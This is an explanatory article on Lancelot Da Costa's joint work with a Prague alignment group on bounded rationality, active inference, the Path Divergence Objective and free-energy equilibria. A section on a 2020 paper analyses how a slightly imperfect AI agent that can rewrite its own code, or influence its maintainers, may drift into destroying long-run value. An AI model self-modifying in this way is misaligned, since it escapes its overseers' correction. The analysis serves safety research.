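# Lancelot Da Costa's work with the Alignment of Complex Systems group on boundedly rational agents

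## The people, the papers and the ideas they started from

Lancelot Da Costa is a mathematician who works on active inference, a theory that describes perception and action as one process of fitting a model of the world. In 2024 he wrote three papers with members of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, which studies how AI systems, people and institutions with different goals fit together. One is a roadmap for research on AI that learns what people prefer and acts accordingly. The other two are about boundedly rational agents, which cannot always find the best action because their computation, information or time is limited. People are boundedly rational, and so is any machine that has to act before it has finished its calculations. The standard theory of choice, in which an agent always takes the action with the highest expected payoff, leaves out these limits.

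### Da Costa and the Prague group

Da Costa earned his doctorate in the mathematics department of Imperial College London in 2023. His supervisors were Grigorios Pavliotis, who specialises in the equations of random motion, and Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who proposed the free energy principle. According to that principle, anything that persists behaves as though it were minimising variational free energy, which is roughly a measure of how improbable its sensory data are under its model of the world.

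Da Costa's earlier degrees were in mathematics at EPFL and Toronto, pure mathematics at Cambridge and brain sciences at University College London, according to the podcast ML Street Talk. Da Costa (2023) recalled in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* that a friend told him about the principle at Cambridge, and that it excited him although he did not understand it. After a year of working with Friston, he concluded that it was still "a physicist's intuition" without a rigorous mathematical foundation, and he made supplying one his doctoral project. The thesis leaves out almost all of his work on artificial intelligence from the same years, which he said was aimed at agents that are robust, explainable and safe to interact with.

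*Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues, late 2025) lists Da Costa's affiliations as the VERSES AI Research Lab and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a German research institute. VERSES is a company built around active inference and says it is committed to "following through on the promise of Active Inference". Da Costa therefore works for a firm with a stake in the theory, which is relevant when weighing his more hopeful statements about it.

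The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group started in 2022 at Charles University's Center for Theoretical Studies, a small institute that also houses statistical physicists, evolutionary biologists and anthropologists. A nonprofit also supports the group, so it can pay competitive salaries. Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak were its core members. They wanted to study what they called alignment interfaces, the boundaries between systems with different goals, such as an AI and its developers, or the developers and a government. Most research studies one boundary at a time and assumes the others need no attention. Kulveit and Gavenčiak suspected the problems at different boundaries interact strongly, and they wanted a mathematical account of agents made up of other agents, such as firms made up of people.

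Filan (2024) introduces Kulveit as the group's principal investigator in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety research. The Prague group was interested in active inference before it worked with Da Costa. A 2023 workshop paper, listed under Kulveit's name in the paper index ML Anthology, treats large language models as atypical active inference agents.

### The joint papers

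David Hyland of Oxford led *Free-Energy Equilibria*, which is about how several bounded agents behave towards one another. He wrote it with Gavenčiak, Da Costa, Conor Heins, Vojtech Kovarik, Julian Gutierrez, Michael Wooldridge and Kulveit. They presented it at a workshop on human feedback and AI alignment at ICML 2024, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Gavenčiak led the next paper, *Path Divergence Objective* (2024), with Hyland, Da Costa, Wooldridge and Kulveit. *Path Divergence Objective* models a single bounded agent that sees only part of its environment. It was a poster at the NeuroAI workshop of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. Workshops generally take shorter and less finished work than the conferences that host them.

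Da Costa led *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, a long research roadmap for AI systems that learn how the world is structured, including other agents' preferences. He posted it as a preprint in September 2024 and later revised it. Its eight authors include Gavenčiak, Hyland and Friston but not Kulveit, so it would be wrong to read the roadmap as the Prague group's own programme. Da Costa and colleagues still cited it as a preprint in November 2025.

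No fourth joint paper appears in the public indexes. Da Costa's CSAuthors bibliography page lists no 2025 papers with the Prague group, and Kulveit's only 2025 entry at ML Anthology is a position paper, with other co-authors, on people gradually losing influence to AI. Such indexes are incomplete, but the visible joint work consists of two workshop papers and a roadmap, all first released within about half a year.

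### Bounded rationality

The idea of a boundedly rational agent comes from the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) traces the idea from an article Simon published in 1955 to later work in cognitive science, where researchers treat judgement as computation and explicitly account for the resources it uses.

Simon argued that we can judge a decision only in light of the constraints its maker faced. Nobody has the information, computing power or time to compare all possible futures, so people look for an option that is good enough and stop there. Simon called this satisficing. Someone selling a house, for example, sets a price they can live with and takes the first offer above it instead of waiting for the highest possible bid. The same reasoning fits software agents, and *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies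 it to questions such as when an agent should stop working or hand a problem to a human supervisor.

Bounded rationality is different from irrationality. A chess player with ten seconds on the clock who finds a decent move but misses the winning one has done nothing foolish. With an hour, the same player would probably find a better move, because the error comes from the time limit and shrinks as the limit loosens. A player who wants to win but resigns a won game out of pique is being irrational, and more time wouldn't help. Simon later distinguished two standards of rationality. Economists ask whether a choice was the best one for the given goals (substantive rationality), while psychologists ask whether the way of reaching it was sensible (procedural rationality). The hurried chess player meets only the procedural standard.

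The two workshop papers use the vocabulary more loosely. In their model, Gavenčiak and colleagues use one adjustable number to vary an agent from "highly irrational to perfectly rational", so irrationality is the far end of the same scale. The agents in *Free-Energy Equilibria* can have incorrect models of the world as well as limited rationality, so they may believe the wrong things and, separately, choose badly given what they believe.

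### Putting a price on a change of habit

Calculating how far a limited agent will fall short of the best action requires a measure of the effort needed to find that action. A common measure comes from information theory and requires writing habits and beliefs as probability distributions. A probability distribution is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and the probabilities add up to one. It can serve as a very small model of the world, as when a forecast gives tomorrow a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of being dry. It can also describe behaviour, such as that of a commuter who has two routes to work and, out of habit, uses each half the time.

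The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution $p$ is from another, $q$:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. If the commuter switches from a 50/50 split to taking the faster route nine days in ten, the divergence of the new behaviour from the old is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37 nats. The nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms; a fair coin toss carries 0.69 nats, or one bit. Dropping the slower route altogether would give a divergence of 0.69 nats. The divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, because the order of the two distributions matters. Swapping them in the 90/10 case gives 0.51 nats.

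In *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026), the divergence from default behaviour is what an agent pays for choosing well. The agent looks for the behaviour $p$ that maximises expected value minus this cost:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[U]-\frac{1}{\beta}D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

Here $U$ is the value of each action, $p_0$ is the default, and a larger $\beta$ means a smaller penalty for departing from the default. The best behaviour is the default reweighted by value, with $p(a)$ proportional to $p_0(a)e^{\beta U(a)}$. In physics, a system at fixed temperature solves the same optimisation problem when it minimises its free energy, which is where the name comes from. The analogy is purely mathematical and does not imply that the agent has a temperature.

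Suppose the faster route saves ten minutes and $\beta$ is 0.22 per minute. Taking it nine days in ten instead of half the time saves an average of four minutes a day, but the penalty for changing the habit is equivalent to about 1.7 minutes, so the net gain is 2.3 minutes. Taking it every day would save five minutes with a penalty of about 3.2, for a net gain of only 1.8. The commuter therefore does best to keep taking the slower route occasionally. With a larger $\beta$, the best behaviour approaches taking the fast route every day, and as $\beta$ falls to zero, it returns to the old habit of taking each route half the time. $\beta$ serves as the rationality parameter in models of this kind. It also makes Simon's point calculable, since an occasional slow journey is the best choice for an agent with this penalty for change.

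*On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) also uses KL divergence, as the penalty an agent incurs for moving from its prior beliefs to new ones. Active inference represents goals, as well as beliefs, as probability distributions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) compares the usual agent, whose goals are given by a utility function, with an active-inference agent, whose goals are given by a distribution over what it will observe. Taking the logarithm of that distribution gives the utility function.

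### Why the kind of bound matters

Four years before the joint papers, Gavenčiak had worked, without Da Costa, on a case in which the kind of limit an agent has matters a great deal. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak asked what happens when an imperfect agent can rewrite itself. A capable AI system might do this by editing its own code, or indirectly, by influencing the people who maintain it. Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved in 2016 that the option to self-modify is harmless for a perfectly rational agent that foresees the consequences of a change and judges them by its current goals, since such an agent has no reason to give itself different goals.

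At every step in the model, the agent chooses an action in the world and the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that it will follow at the next step. Each step yields a value between 0 and 1. The agent discounts future value by a factor $\gamma$ per step, with $\gamma$ below 1, so its discounted total is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. Tětek and colleagues compared four kinds of imperfection by how much value the agent could lose to each in the worst case, counted afresh from step $t$ onwards. The last column below evaluates their formulas for $\gamma=0.9$ and an error $\varepsilon$ of 0.01.

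| Kind of bound | What is off | Worst-case loss from step $t$ on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded optimisation | Takes actions worth up to $\varepsilon$ less than the best | $\min\left(\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1},\ 1/(1-\gamma)\right)$ | 0.01 at step 1, 1.7 at step 50, all 10 from step 67 |
| Misaligned | Misjudges the value of each step by up to $\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ | 0.2 at any step |
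| Ignorant | Gets probabilities wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ | $2/(1-\gamma)-2/(1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon))$ | 1.65 at any step |
| Impatient | Discounts the future too steeply | Depends only on the true and the mistaken discount factor | Does not grow with $t$ |

Only the loss in the first row grows with time, and it grows exponentially. Suppose that a change to the agent's policy will destroy value $\delta$ from step $t$ onwards. At step 1 the agent discounts that future loss to $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. If it tolerates mistakes of up to $\varepsilon$, it may let the change through whenever $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ is no more than $\varepsilon$. The later the damage starts, the more of it the agent may accept, up to the loss of all remaining value.

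Unlike a slightly careless optimiser, an agent that has wrong beliefs but always makes the best choice given those beliefs cannot drift in this way. It never adopts a successor that looks worse to it, so its error does not grow. Its false beliefs can still do harm. If the error in its probabilities is 0.1 rather than 0.01, the formula gives a possible loss of about 9.5 out of 10 from the first step. One cannot rank the rows by size, because $\varepsilon$ measures something different in each.

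In their slides, Tětek and colleagues blamed the problem on exponential discounting. An agent's owner who truly cares less about later years loses at most $\varepsilon$ and need not worry. The problem affects people who care about the long run but added discounting because planning without it was too hard to compute.

Tětek and colleagues listed the strong assumptions behind their analysis. The agent can rewrite itself without limit at any moment, no human can step in to correct it, and the formulas describe the worst case, so a given agent may do much better. The analysis also sets a hard limit on the size of errors, whereas real errors are mostly small and occasionally large. They therefore suggested repeating it with an information-theoretic model of bounded rationality, in which an agent is penalized, in nats, for departing from its defaults. In 2024 Gavenčiak, Hyland, Da Costa, Wooldridge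 and Kulveit built a model that penalizes information processing, but they used it to describe how a limited agent acts and explores and did not cover self-modification.

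## How active inference says which systems are agents and what they want

Active inference starts by drawing a boundary around a system, and later includes what the system wants in a score for its actions. The roadmap by Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues sets out the derivation in a few pages.

### From a boundary to beliefs

The derivation divides the world into four sets of states. External states $\eta$ are everything outside the system, and internal states $\mu$ are everything inside it. The boundary $b$ between them consists of sensory states $o$, which internal states do not directly influence, and active states $a$, which external states do not directly influence. This boundary is a Markov blanket if, once its state is known, the internal states give no further information about the external states. Da Costa and colleagues usually draw it around the brain rather than the body, so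 a person's arm belongs to the external world, and the brain senses where the arm is and acts to move it.

The next step is to treat the probability distribution over all these states as a model of the world. The evidence for this model is the probability of what happened under the model, and it is higher when the internal and active states follow a more probable course given what the senses receive. One can therefore describe whatever a system typically does as gathering evidence for a model. The roadmap calls this a tautology and builds everything else on it.

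Internal states then take the role of beliefs. Each one corresponds to a probability distribution $Q(\eta)$ over the outside, much as the position of a barometer needle corresponds to a forecast. Under some further assumptions about how the system moves, its internal and active states change so as to lower the variational free energy:

$$F=-\ln P(b)+D_{KL}\big(Q(\eta)\,\|\,P(\eta\mid b)\big)$$

The first term is the surprise, which is large when the state of the boundary is improbable under the model. The second is a KL divergence, which measures how far the system's beliefs are from the ones Bayes' rule would give. It is never negative, so $F$ is never smaller than the surprise. This bound is useful because calculating the surprise directly requires summing over every possible external cause, which is usually impractical.

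Perception and action can both lower the same quantity, $F$. Suppose someone's model gives a probability of 0.8 that the heating is on. The room feels warm with probability 0.9 if the heating is on and 0.2 if it is off. The room now feels cold. If the person keeps the belief they started with, $F$ is 1.89 nats. Bayes' rule gives a probability of two thirds that the heating is off, and adopting that belief lowers $F$ to 1.43, the lowest value that a change of belief alone can reach. If the person then turns on the heating and the room feels warm again, $F$ falls to 0.27.

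### Scoring a course of action

To plan, an agent needs a score for observations it has not made yet. This is the expected free energy, $G$. Leaving out the past data on which every term depends, it is:

$$G(a)=\underbrace{D_{KL}\big(P(\eta\mid a)\,\|\,P(\eta)\big)}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P(\eta\mid a)}\big[-\ln P(o\mid\eta)\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Risk measures how much the external states the agent predicts under course of action $a$ differ from the states it prefers. Ambiguity measures how unpredictable the agent's observations would be even if it knew the external state. A thermometer that gives random readings is highly ambiguous. Someone who drops their keys at night and looks first under the streetlight is reducing ambiguity, because the light lets them see whether the keys are there.

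In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024), Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues prove that a broad class of systems behaves as if it used this score. They assume that the agent and its environment evolve together as a random process, that the number of possible histories is countable, and that the agent is "precise", meaning that a sufficiently detailed account of external events determines everything the agent observes and does. They argue that people are precise because they are large enough to obey classical mechanics, whereas a microscopic particle jostled by heat is not precise.

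The proof uses the rules of probability to write $-\ln P(a)$, the improbability of a course of action, as a sum of four expected logarithms. Two of them measure the uncertainty left about the agent's observations and actions once the whole course of external events is known. For a precise agent, both terms are zero, and the other two add up to $G$. A precise agent is therefore more likely to take a course of action with lower expected free energy.

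The result depends on an unusual meaning of "preference". In the theorem, the preferred course of events is the one that is probable given the past, averaged over what the agent might do. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster will almost certainly lose, so by this definition the beginner strongly prefers to lose. This isn't a problem when researchers build an agent and specify its preferences themselves. But they can't use the theorem to discover what an existing agent is trying to do, particularly one that often fails.

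### Wants as probabilities

In a built agent, the preference distribution is the part of the world model that specifies how probable each outcome should be from the agent's point of view. There is no separate reward. Suppose an agent's preference distribution assigns 0.9 to warm and 0.1 to cold, and ambiguity is zero, so only risk counts. The agent can choose among three actions that lead to warmth with different probabilities.

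| Predicted outcome | Expected log preference | Entropy of the prediction | Risk in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm with probability 0.9 | −0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Certainly warm | −0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Warm or cold with equal probability | −1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |

An agent that maximised expected log preference would choose certain warmth. The active-inference agent chooses the first action and accepts cold one time in ten, because it tries to match its predicted outcomes to the preferred distribution. Its risk is the negative expected log preference, minus the entropy (the spread) of the prediction, so a wider spread of predicted outcomes counts in an action's favour. This choice is sensible if a preference of 0.9 for warmth means "I should be warm about nine tenths of the time", but odd if it means "I like warmth much more than cold".

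The difference shrinks as preferences sharpen. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, turn a reward $R$ into preferences by making the probability of each state proportional to $e^{\beta R}$. In the example, doubling $\beta$ raises the preference for warmth from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1. Certain warmth then diverges from this preference by 0.012 nats and a 0.9 chance of warmth by 0.127, so the agent now picks certain warmth from the three options. As $\beta$ grows without limit, only the states with the highest reward keep any probability, and the plan with the lowest expected free energy is also one with the highest expected reward. If several plans tie on reward, the agent picks the one that leaves the most future states open.

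When an agent plans more than one step ahead, the standard algorithm scores a first move by adding up contributions from every sequence of actions that could follow it, including sequences the agent would abandon once it saw where the first move had led. Da Costa and colleagues proved that this guarantees the reward-maximising choice only when planning a single step. A newer version, sophisticated inference, assumes that the agent will also choose well later on. It works back from the last decision and maximises reward over any finite number of steps. Both results assume that the agent knows how its actions change the world and what the rewards are. If the agent sees the world only partly, the results also require it to infer the hidden state exactly, which practical versions of the algorithm generally do not do.

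Some advocates go further and treat the utility theory of economics as a special case of active inference. Part of their evidence is a T-shaped maze that Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues simulated. One upper arm pays $1,000 per step, the other costs $1,000 per step, and a cue at the bottom shows which is which. With two moves, the active-inference agent reads the cue and then collects $1,000. For their reward maximiser, the expected reward is zero everywhere, so it makes its first move at random.

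Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, objects that economists would model the choice differently, with an agent that compares whole plans. An agent that guesses an arm, then stays in or moves to the right one, has an equal chance of getting $2,000 or nothing, while an agent that reads the cue is sure of $1,000. Both plans average $1,000, so anyone who values the second thousand less than the first will read the cue. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues had conceded that small changes to the rewards, such as making the loss $1,001, would produce the same behaviour, but considered such tuning arbitrary. Kuhn replies that economists have studied utility functions with diminishing returns since the eighteenth century, and that these are more principled than a hand-picked penalty.

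Kuhn also describes a common attitude to risk that active inference cannot express. A paraglider can try for a 1 km peak with a 60% chance of success or a 1.5 km peak with a 40% chance, and falls into a chasm if the attempt fails. Both options average 0.6 km and are equally uncertain, so an active-inference agent whose preferences follow height is indifferent. A cautious utility maximiser chooses the lower peak. One could build caution into the preference distribution, but Kuhn doubts that this fits the physical spirit of the theory. That doubt seems overdone, since the roadmap already describes preferences as belonging to the agent's own perspective. Even so, the special-case claim holds only for plain reward and under the conditions of the proof by Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues. Kuhn found that active inference more closely matches utility maximisers with limited capacity to deliberate,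 which are closely related to the agents in the joint papers.

An older objection, the dark room problem, is that an agent built to avoid surprise should shut itself in a dark, silent room and stay there. The usual reply is that surprise depends on the world model. If the room in the earlier example were certain to be cold, staying in it would carry a penalty of 2.30 nats, however predictable it was. Ambiguity gives the agent no reason to leave, because in total darkness every external state produces the same observation, so only the preference distribution can give it one. This answers the objection, but it means that minimising free energy explains why an animal seeks food and light only once someone has put those preferences into the model. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that behaviour depends only on the world model and that choosing the right one is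 an open problem.

### Which systems count as agents

Active inference needs a further test to pick out agents, because the first steps of the derivation also apply to a stone. A stone has a boundary, its surface, and its interior interacts with the world only through that boundary. After a day in the sun the interior is warm, so its state carries information about the weather, and one could say that the stone infers the weather. Requiring a system to be precise does not exclude stones either, since they obey classical mechanics.

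In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), Friston, Da Costa and others sort "particles", their word for anything with such a boundary, by how their parts affect one another. Inert particles, which presumably include stones, have no active states, while active particles do. In "strange" particles, the active states have no direct effect on the internal states, so the internal states can register the system's own actions only through their effects on its senses. Such a system looks as if it infers its own actions as well as what is happening outside, and Friston, Da Costa and others suggest that this gives it an appearance of agency.

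This test separates stones from animals, but some very simple machines also seem to pass it. In a thermostat, the heater affects the switch only by warming the thermometer, so by its wiring a thermostat appears to be strange. As the phrase "looks as if" implies, the classification shows when a system can be described as having beliefs about its actions, but does not establish that it has them.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They require that an agent's actions be based on its beliefs and desires, follow rationally from its model of the world, and have causes that an observer can trace to its internal states. They measure agency by empowerment, the most information that an agent's choice of action can carry about what it will observe next. Empowerment is zero if all the agent's actions lead to the same observation, and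 $\log_2 n$ bits if each of $n$ actions leads to a different one.

Their example is another T-maze, with cheese in one arm, an electric shock in the other and a cue at the bottom. An agent that enters either arm cannot leave. At the start the agent has three actions but only 1 bit of empowerment, because left and right offer the same even chance of cheese or shock. If it enters an arm, its empowerment drops to zero. If it reads the cue first, all three actions have distinct, predictable results and its empowerment rises to 1.585 bits, the maximum for three actions. An agent that minimises expected free energy reads the cue for the information, and so gains control over its future.

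Wilson and colleagues call these low, intermediate and high agency, but the same agent passes through all of them by moving around the maze. So the measure depends on the agent's situation at least as much as on what kind of system it is. It also leaves out what the agent wants. An agent that loves cheese will always read the cue and then go to the cheese, so if one counts only the actions it would take, its empowerment is zero throughout. Wilson and colleagues note this. They also note a technical weakness, which is that empowerment is at its maximum from the start in a standard software version of the maze that records observations in more detail. Anyone using the measure must also decide beforehand which states are actions, and so must already have picked out the agent.

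### Is the principle too general, or not general enough?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argued in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023) that the principle is a tautology, and that anything derived from it can be derived directly from its premises. Byrnes thinks a principle that covers both bacteria and human brains is a poor starting point for understanding brains. He also finds a thermostat easier to understand as a feedback controller than as a device that predicts a temperature and acts to make the prediction come true.

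Friston, Da Costa and others had largely granted the first point in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), where they call the principle "(almost) tautological". They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which nobody can falsify either, but which lets a physicist calculate the path of a particular ball. The comparison is fair, but it also shows the limit of the defence, because a modeller has to supply the agent's world model just as a physicist has to supply the forces on the ball. Experiments can test that model, but a successful test supports the model more than the principle.

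Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, made nearly the opposite complaint, that the principle applies to far fewer systems than its advocates had said. They analyzed the simplest systems that could qualify, whose parts influence one another weakly and linearly, with some random noise. Removing all direct links between inside and outside did not guarantee a Markov blanket, because influences travel around the loop of perception and action and leave the two sides correlated. The required conditions held only when agent and environment affected each other symmetrically, which is rare in living things.

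Aguilera and colleagues also object that the mathematics describes the average direction of change over many possible histories, while a single system may do something quite different. They compare this to saying that a population maximises fitness on average, which reveals little about what one animal will do next. In one of their examples, the average pointed away from a resting point that the system was spiralling towards.

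In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022), Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, who both have ties to VERSES, accepted the calculations but denied that they undermine the principle. The version in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* describes whole paths and drops one assumption that Aguilera and colleagues had examined, that the system has settled into a steady state, but it still needs the boundary. This dispute matters less when active inference is used to build agents, because the designer can stipulate the boundary, the world model and the preferences. Aguilera and colleagues say that models of the brain inspired by the principle do not depend entirely on its mathematical core, though these models draw much of their intellectual support from it. The objections most affect the claim that physics alone is enough to identify agents and what they want.

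## The joint models of one bounded agent and of several

In the early 2010s, Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun developed the formula behind the commuter's choice of route, and both workshop papers extend it. Under this formula, an agent weighs expected utility against a penalty for departing from its default behaviour, and the penalty shrinks as the rationality parameter $\beta$ grows. If two actions have utilities 1 and 0 and the agent is equally likely to take either by default, it picks the better one 50% of the time when $\beta$ is 0, 73% when it is 1 and 99.3% when it is 5.

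This formula is linked to game theory even with only one agent. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, proved that the agent behaves as if it were playing against an adversary who can lower the payoffs of its actions, but incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with the reduction. The adversary does best by making the agent indifferent between its options. In the example, the adversary lowers the payoff of the better action by exactly 1 more than that of the worse one.

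The doctoral thesis *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Hyland, 2026) contains the full mathematics of the two joint models and lists Gavenčiak and Hyland as equal contributors to both papers. The thesis may develop the models further than the workshop versions did.

### Comparing predicted and preferred histories

The Path Divergence Objective (PDO) applies the Ortega and Braun formula to an agent that acts over several steps and cannot see the whole state of the world. A history $h$ is a complete record of hidden states, observations and actions from start to finish. The agent has a world model $Q(h)$, which combines its beliefs about the world with its policy, and a default version of the same thing, $Q_0(h)$, which represents its habits before it has done any thinking. It chooses $Q$ to maximise:

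$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U(h)]-\frac{1}{\beta}D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0)$$

Hyland then turns utility into a preference distribution over histories, $\tilde P(h)$, proportional to $e^{\beta U(h)}$. Maximising the expression above is equivalent to minimising the PDO:

$$G=D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,\tilde P)-\mathbb{E}_Q[\ln Q_0(h)]$$

The first term compares the histories the agent predicts with those it prefers. The second is large when the agent plans something improbable under its defaults.

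Since $\beta$ always multiplies utility, doubling $\beta$ has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every utility. An observer therefore cannot tell a careful agent with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences.

Gavenčiak and colleagues describe the PDO as derived from fundamental physical principles, including embodiment and the resources needed to process information. Embodiment means that the agent affects the world, and learns about it, only through a Markov blanket, so it sees only part of its environment. The argument about resources relies on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. At room temperature that minimum is about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules, negligible for a brain that runs on roughly 20 watts. So physics supports the idea that thinking uses resources, but a modeller cannot work out from it how hard a habit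 is to break. Hyland assumes that the resources used are proportional to the KL divergence, citing earlier work that derives this from axioms.

That assumption is questionable when actions have a natural order. Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025), in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, point to problems with KL divergence and related measures in such cases. Suppose a shop usually charges £10, and by default is equally unlikely to charge £11 or £50. Switching to either price then carries the same KL penalty, although £50 is a far bigger change. Wasserstein distance takes account of how far probability moves as well as how much of it moves.

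The formula also lets an agent that is free to choose all of $Q$ improve its score by becoming more optimistic, because expected utility is calculated under the agent's own beliefs. For example, someone planning a picnic could decide to believe that it won't rain. Hyland avoids this when modelling planning by fixing the agent's beliefs about how the world works and letting only the policy change. In a separate chapter on belief change, Hyland uses the same effect to model motivated reasoning.

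### Where curiosity comes from

Gavenčiak and colleagues say that the PDO captures curiosity, novelty-seeking and the gap between what people intend and what they do. Their argument splits the first term of the objective into three parts. Writing $s$, $o$ and $a$ for whole sequences of hidden states, observations and actions, $D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,\tilde P)$ equals:

$$-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(Q(s|o,a)\,\|\,Q(s|a))\big]}_{\text{information gain}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(Q(o|s,a)\,\|\,\tilde P(o|a))\big]}_{\text{mismatch in observations}}+\underbrace{D_{KL}(Q(a)\,\|\,\tilde P(a))}_{\text{intention–behaviour gap}}$$

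Information gain has a minus sign, so an agent that minimises the whole expression seeks observations that reveal the hidden state, which is the curiosity. The mismatch in observations contains an entropy term that favours varied observations, which Hyland interprets as a taste for novelty. The last part compares what the agent expects to do with what it prefers to do. If someone prefers to cycle to work nine days in ten but expects to cycle only half the time, this part equals 0.51 nats. Such a gap can persist when closing it would increase the rest of the objective by more than it reduces this part, for instance because the agent's habits are strong.

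The derivation requires $\tilde P(s|o,a)=Q(s|o,a)$. Hyland interprets this to mean that the agent has preferences about its observations and actions but not directly about hidden states. However, an ordinary utility function that depends only on observations and actions generally fails the condition, because the preference distribution built from it assigns equal probability to every hidden history with the same observations.

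This matters because the second term of the PDO cancels much of the first. When only the policy can change, the parts of $Q$ and $Q_0$ that describe the world are identical and drop out, as Hyland's algebra shows. If the condition holds, the bonus for varied observations disappears, and curiosity comes only from a penalty for being left uncertain about the hidden state. For example, if two actions are otherwise equally attractive, but one reveals which of two equally likely states is real and the other reveals nothing, an agent that chooses each equally often by default will choose the informative one two times in three. If preferences come from an ordinary utility function over observations and actions, even this penalty disappears, and the agent values information only for the utility it will bring. The PDO can therefore produce curiosity for its own sake only with a particular kind of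 preference distribution.

### A test in a maze

Hyland tested the PDO in another simulated T-maze with a cue, with a reward of 1 in one arm and a punishment of −4 in the other. The agent can visit two locations, and Hyland varied the penalty for visiting the cue. The best plan is to read the cue and then collect the reward if the penalty is less than 1, and to do nothing if it is more.

An agent that minimised expected free energy stopped reading the cue once the cost exceeded the value of information in its formula. The sophisticated version kept reading it at costs between 1 and 1.5, where doing nothing would have been better. Above 1.5, it entered an arm at random to find out where the reward was and then corrected itself if necessary, averaging −0.5. The PDO agents changed their behaviour smoothly with the cost and came closer to the best plan as $\beta$ rose from 1 to 16.

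The PDO turns into expected-utility maximisation as $\beta$ grows, so movement towards the best plan was guaranteed. Hyland presents the simulation as a comparison of styles of behaviour, not a contest for reward. The more informative measurement is how much control each plan requires. Each step has four possible moves, so a fully determined plan takes 2 bits more control per step than choosing at random, or 4 bits in all. When the cue costs exactly 1, doing nothing and reading the cue are equally good, so an agent can mix the two plans and needs only 3 bits.

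Hyland did not compare the model with human or animal behaviour. The model also does not reduce the computation needed for planning. Hyland's algorithm works back through every sequence of observations the agent could encounter, so its running time can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and an agent short of computing time could not use it. Hyland acknowledges that the model leaves out the resources needed to learn about the world and to infer the hidden state.

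### Several agents at once

Others had already extended the Ortega and Braun formula to groups. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) uses it to explain why limited agents that work together specialise. Each agent can concentrate on fewer tasks, but the group then needs a hierarchy to coordinate its members. *Free-Energy Equilibria* covers the more general case, in which agents may have conflicting goals.

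The setting is a game with a fixed number of steps, in which all players act at the same time and each sees only part of what is happening. Each agent $i$ has its own default policy, rationality parameter $\beta_i$ and world model, which includes beliefs about what the others will do. Its preference distribution covers whole histories, so it can include what happens to other players. Hyland suggests that empathy and a dislike of inequality could enter the model this way.

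A free-energy equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent can lower its own PDO by changing its policy alone. For every agent $i$ and every alternative policy $\hat\pi_i$:

$$G_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\le G_i(\hat\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$$

Here $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all the other agents. A Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, is the same idea with expected utility in place of the PDO, so no player can raise their own expected utility by changing only their own policy.

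Hyland also defines a version for agents that coordinate through a shared random signal, such as a traffic light. Each agent must decide whether to follow the signal before seeing it. In ordinary game theory this gives a coarse correlated equilibrium. Hyland includes it partly because players who learn from repeated play often do not settle on one set of policies, and a correlated equilibrium can describe their average behaviour.

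Hyland proves that as every $\beta_i$ grows without limit, the two kinds of free-energy equilibrium approach Nash and coarse correlated equilibria respectively. There is also an exact result for games in which everyone moves once. A set of independent policies is a free-energy equilibrium if and only if, for every agent:

$$\pi_i(a_i)\propto \pi_i^0(a_i)\,e^{\beta_i u_i(a_i;\,\pi_{-i})}$$

Here $u_i$ is the expected utility of an action given what the others do, and $\pi_i^0$ is the default policy. If the default policy gives every action the same probability, this is the logit form of quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in the 1990s to describe players who choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always the best one. So for one-move games, the joint model adds only the default policy to quantal response equilibrium.

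Every one-move game has at least one such equilibrium. Hyland leaves open whether longer games do too, arguing that the space of policies is infinite-dimensional. But the chapter considers only finite games of fixed length, where a policy is a finite table of probabilities, so the question may be easier than Hyland suggests.

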